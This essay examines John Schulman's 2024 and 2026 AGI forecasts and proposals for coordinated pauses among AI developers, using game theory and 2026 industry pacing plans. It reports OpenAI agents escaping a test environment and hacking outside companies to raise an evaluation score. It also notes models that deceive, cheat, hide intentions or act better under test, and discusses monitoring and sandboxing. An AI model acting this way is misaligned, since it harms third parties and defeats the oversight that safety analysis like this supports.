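When METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November, it found models weak at those that call for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than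 people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and there is no quick automatic check for whether a research idea is worth a year of someone's time. The taste and tolerance for ambiguity that Schulman named in 2024 remain the obvious gaps.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) suggests that people inside the laboratories might expect their replacements too soon because they see engineering getting much faster and assume the rest of research will follow. He expects models to become superhuman at engineering on large clusters of chips within a few years, which would make good ideas more valuable than good execution. Schulman's own habits in late 2025 fit this picture. He was still choosing what to work on, and in a December interview with Cursor he described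 using AI tools to search the literature and develop ideas, according to daily.dev.

### Schulman's dates in September 2026

Patel opened the September conversation by asking why, other than war or regulation, the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036. Schulman described a cycle in which a new model comes out and people say "This is AGI", but then "it starts to feel dumb after a month or so". In his account, each release catches up with people in some areas, and its remaining weaknesses, such as poor judgement or an inability to check its own work, then become the bottleneck. He said that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person 100 times more productive.

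Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 100 times faster. A project that took 100 hours now takes 50.5, so the researcher is only about twice as productive. For a tenfold gain, AI would have to take over at least 90 per cent of the work, however fast it was.

Schulman still expects that tenfold gain for AI researchers in about two years, 张 reports. His answer about disappointing models wasn't his main forecast, because Patel had opened by asking why progress might be slow. At the end of the conversation, Schulman predicted a usable remote worker in about one year. It would carry out complex projects over a month, but would be better at some things than others. He expected AI to beat the best human experts at all thinking work done on a computer in three to four years. Millidge agreed with the two-year estimate for researchers, but O'Neill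 said five to ten, because the limit was O'Neill's own ability to absorb results and choose the next experiment.

Three to four years from September 2026 is late 2029 or 2030, close to the 2029 implied by Schulman's answer about his own job. The new milestone is much harder, since it covers every kind of computer work and the best people in each. Schulman also said AI research is comparatively easy to automate because so much of it is code and mathematics. If anything, he has become slightly more optimistic about the speed of progress. The possibility of AGI in two or three years, by May 2027, looks less likely, at least on his 2023 definition of matching people in basically every area. On a looser definition, his uneven remote worker might qualify as AGI only a few months after that.

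Schulman still expected people to decide what they want from AI, even if it took over all the technical work. He said post-training teams, like the one he used to work on, need so many people because somebody has to judge how a model should behave in a wide range of situations.

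## Agreeing on limits if very capable AI came early

Since Schulman couldn't say what would stop a more coherent model from being as good as a human colleague, Patel suggested that OpenAI should plan for AGI to arrive very soon. Schulman agreed that this "would be reasonable". Patel then asked what the plan was if AGI came in the next year or so.

Schulman said OpenAI would want to be careful, and might "slow down a little bit on training and deployment" until it was fairly sure it could handle the system safely, because "our understanding is still rudimentary in a lot of ways". Patel pointed out that OpenAI already tested its models before releasing them, and asked what extra care would involve. Schulman said it might mean not training an even smarter version, or sandboxing it properly, which means running it where it can't affect other computers. It might also mean limiting how widely the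 company deployed it.

Patel then asked about rivals, who would reach the same level while OpenAI waited if AGI turned out to be easier than expected. Schulman found the game theory "a little tough to think through", and remarked that AGI might be two or three years away instead of one. He said "you probably need some coordination", with the larger developers agreeing on reasonable limits, since otherwise each would try to stay ahead and might compromise safety to do so. They could pause training, pause deployment, or avoid the kinds of training that seemed riskier.

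When Patel asked what everyone would be waiting for, Schulman replied, "I don't have a good answer to that." He added that if companies could coordinate like this, the world would already be in a fairly good position. When Patel pressed him, Schulman said that developers could deploy once they felt able to solve the technical problems of alignment "well enough". Their AIs would then act as extensions of people's wills, and safeguards would prevent catastrophic misuse. This answer doesn't explain how anyone would know they had reached that goal.

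### Small steps and evidence for release

Schulman saw the pause as a fallback and hoped companies would never have to "lock things down", because a long halt could lead to what he and Patel called a build-up of potential energy. If developers keep improving their systems but release nothing, the gap between what they have and what everyone else is used to grows, and the world then has to adjust to it all at once. He preferred that companies keep releasing models a little better than the last, match each gain in capability with a gain in safety, and slow down if things started to look scary.

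This is sensible as long as the steps stay small, since a slightly stronger model will usually fail in ways people have already seen. But Schulman thought long-horizon RL might produce sudden jumps in ability, so he couldn't assume the steps would stay small.

Schulman said he had no general answer to how a company would know that a model was safe to release after a sudden jump in ability, but he listed the sort of evidence he would want. Developers would run simulated deployments and have testers try to make the model misbehave, in conditions much more likely to cause failure than real use. During training they would run many evaluations, mostly to check that the model wasn't turning against them, but also to spot sudden gains in ability. They would also make sure the training gave the model no reason to turn against them, which he thought fairly easy, partly because he considered RLHF safe.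 After release, a monitoring system, perhaps another AI, would watch for signs of trouble.

Schulman wanted "defense in depth": a model that behaves very well, strongly resists misuse and is still monitored. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous act in ten. If their failures are unrelated, all three will miss only one act in 1,000, but if they tend to miss the same acts, all three could miss close to one in ten. Monitoring is especially prone to this problem because a capable model may hide its intentions or behave better when it recognises a test.

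By late 2026, something like the build-up Schulman wanted to avoid had begun. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. The companies could still use those models internally to help build the next ones. Schulman had discussed pausing training and deployment, but not this kind of internal use.

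### "Maybe"

Mowshowitz reviewed the interview soon after Schulman became OpenAI's head of alignment. He was impressed that Schulman admitted what he didn't know, and said he himself had never heard a good plan for several companies reaching AGI at about the same time. But he thought Schulman's reactions would slow things down far too little. He also expected the proposed safeguards, mostly larger versions of existing ones, to fail on a system that could outsmart its developers.

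One reader of the review was harsher and objected to how often Schulman said "maybe". The reader thought that sandboxing a dangerous model and limiting its release were the bare minimum, and that Schulman seemed to be guessing from experience instead of describing a plan OpenAI had.

In Schulman's defence, he was then in charge of post-training, and Patel had asked him about a scenario he didn't expect. An honest "maybe" is more useful than a confident plan made up on the spot. Once Patel brought up rivals, Schulman's suggestions also went well beyond slowing down a little. But this defends Schulman better than it defends OpenAI. He had just agreed that the company should plan for an early AGI. If one of its founders couldn't describe the plan, either there wasn't much of one or the people who trained the models didn't know about it.

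### Why waiting is hard

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the race dynamics Schulman described. Developers A and B each have a powerful system that may not be safe, and must decide whether to wait or deploy. Higher numbers are better.

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A deploys** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

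If B waits, A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by waiting. If B deploys, A gets 2 by deploying and 1 by waiting. So A does better by deploying no matter what B does, and the same is true for B. Both deploy and get 2 each, though each would have got 3 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied to the AI companies in the summer of 2026.

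Waiting can become worthwhile if the companies expect to face the same choice again. Each could wait as long as the other does, and deploy in every later round if the other breaks the agreement. Let p be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. A company that keeps the agreement can expect a total of `3 / (1 − p)`. One that breaks it gets 4 now and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of `4 + 2p / (1 − p)`. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when p is one half or more. If p is 0.8, for example, a company can expect 15 from keeping the agreement and 12 from breaking it.

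AGI may be a bad case for this kind of cooperation, because the first company to deploy it might gain such a lead that there is no next round. Secrecy also makes cooperation harder. If a company can cheat for two rounds before its rival notices, p has to be at least 0.71. Inspections that reveal cheating sooner therefore help, even if the inspectors can't punish anyone. A penalty for deploying would help more, since any penalty above 1 point makes waiting the better choice even in a single round.

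The numbers apply only if both companies would rather both wait than both deploy. A company that thinks the danger is small may prefer that both deploy, and then the two have no shared interest in agreeing to wait.

### How many would have to agree?

Schulman thought coordination was possible because building the largest models takes a lot of money and many complicated parts, so few organisations can do it. "It's not like everyone's going to go and recreate this stuff at home", he said. But he wasn't sure how long an agreement could last.

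He was right about the cost, but an agreement among today's leaders might not halt progress at the frontier for long. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot then recall, were closing the gap with the leaders by the summer of 2026, according to Axios, and American laboratories and policymakers feared losing the lead if they slowed down alone. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones continued, the pause would only provide time until someone else had comparable systems.

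However, the gap might not close so quickly. Schulman told Patel that smaller developers could catch up "to a large extent" by training on a stronger model's outputs. Any of today's followers that do this would slow down once the leaders stopped releasing new models to copy. Even so, an agreement would last only if it included Chinese developers, and getting them to join would be much harder than arranging a meeting of a few companies in San Francisco.

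### Keeping people in charge of companies

Later in the interview, Patel raised a similar problem about businesses run by AI. Schulman hoped people would still make the important decisions, even when a model was good enough to run a successful company. Patel doubted this could last. If AI makes everything else in a firm ten times as efficient, the people who must approve its decisions become the slowest part, and firms that remove them will beat the others. The same could happen between countries.

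Schulman said that if this turned out to be true, "you would obviously need some kind of regulation" against companies with no people in the loop. Patel objected that somebody would have to define which decisions were important, watch every firm and get every country to join, including China. Schulman conceded that it would be "non-trivial". Either all countries would have to agree, or all the providers of AI models would have to impose the rule on their customers. Like the pause, the second route depends on only a few organisations controlling the most capable systems, so open-weight models weaken both.

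He also questioned whether firms without people would outcompete firms with them. They might do better most of the time but occasionally fail badly, because AIs handle very unusual situations less well. Making people liable for the damage would then give owners a reason to keep a person in charge. Schulman thought it might be fine to let AIs run the firms if they became better at running everything and completely benevolent, but he considered that a long way off.

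His point about rare failures is a good one, but competition may not reward caution in time. A firm that saves money by being less careful, and so runs a one per cent chance of disaster each year, has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one for a decade. By then its more careful rivals may have gone out of business.

### A worked-out scheme from 2023

The previous September, Alaga and Schuett, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had set out how a pause might work. In *Coordinated pausing*, they proposed that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or designing biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and any similar models, holds back their release, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. Other developers hear of the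 result and do the same. The first developer isolates the model, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer, and everyone resumes only when the model meets certain safety thresholds.

The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between the companies, a single auditor that tests all their models, or law. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products may break antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett identified as a major obstacle. An outside body such as an auditor could reduce that risk by passing on warnings, so the companies would not have to deal with one another directly.

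Schulman's pause would begin when AGI arrived, and the companies might disagree about whether it had. A failed test is a much clearer trigger. The scheme also offers the right kind of answer to Patel's "until what?", since work restarts when models meet a standard. But it doesn't set that standard. Alaga and Schuett call the danger threshold one of the most important and most difficult parts of their proposal, and leave it for others to set. They cite a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts thought laboratories should pause on finding "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", though that is easier to agree on while nobody has defined "sufficiently dangerous".

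### Pacing in 2026

Two years after the interview, Schulman's fallback had become a common position among AI developers. In June 2026 Anthropic asked laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had paused training because of the incident.

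The same month, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and rules that countries would need to control the speed of automated AI research, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Schulman is listed first among the signatories, who also include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In a personal comment, he said the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, and that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

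Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. It matters in the two-developer game because a company willing to wait still has to deploy if it expects its rival to. A public list of signatures gives each company some reason to expect restraint from the others, though signing a statement is much easier than delaying a product.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki went further, hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan on 12 September, and within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. In an earlier essay, Amodei had called stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable, partly because authoritarian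 countries would keep going.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter most for keeping these agreements, because they make cheating harder to hide.

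Amodei also discussed what developers would do with the extra time, a question close to Patel's. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little about the dangers from such weak models, and compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can deceive and cheat, so researchers have something to study. He believed even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to want the time, but it leaves open what researchers would have to find before development could speed up again.

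Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on both AI's improvement of itself and the general pace of progress. He still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of the proposed limits would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic itself had adopted a 14-day wait, though Amodei said the company might lengthen it over time.

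Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought this absurdly little. The post assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would follow once AI was improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, less than three months, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, roughly giving Amodei his extra year. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

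A waiting period also ends on a set date, regardless of what anyone has learned by then. Another of Anthropic's measures comes closer to answering Patel because it includes a condition. The company delayed pre-training its next model from November to January, and The Straits Times reported that it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. However, Anthropic itself decides whether that progress is satisfactory.

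On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI wanted developers to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before crossing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair, since a company that has to prove something before it continues is more constrained than one that doesn't. But "sufficient" is about as open to interpretation as Schulman's "well enough".

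### Collusion and capture

Some critics thought the companies wanted regulation that would serve them instead of restraining them. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Sacks argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of complying, but that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses customise. His objection to broad rules is fair, but it applies less to a law that covers only the most advanced models, which is what Amodei outlined.

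The worry about collusion is harder to dismiss. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes a demand that the companies stop pretending they need antitrust law out of the way to "form a cartel". To a customer, an agreement to delay better products for safety can look just like an agreement to delay them for profit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Schulman's suggestion that laboratories design the mechanisms first could save time, but it raises the same worry about collusion if they also put them into effect without a government's approval.

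Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks preferred that the laboratories slow down on their own, with product liability rather than an approval regime to discipline them. In the two-developer game, a company that slows down alone gets the worst result, 1 point, unless liability would cost its rival enough to make it slow down too. Liability might do that for ordinary harms, but it is weaker against a catastrophe because a company can't pay out more than it has.

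The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies agreed on safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.
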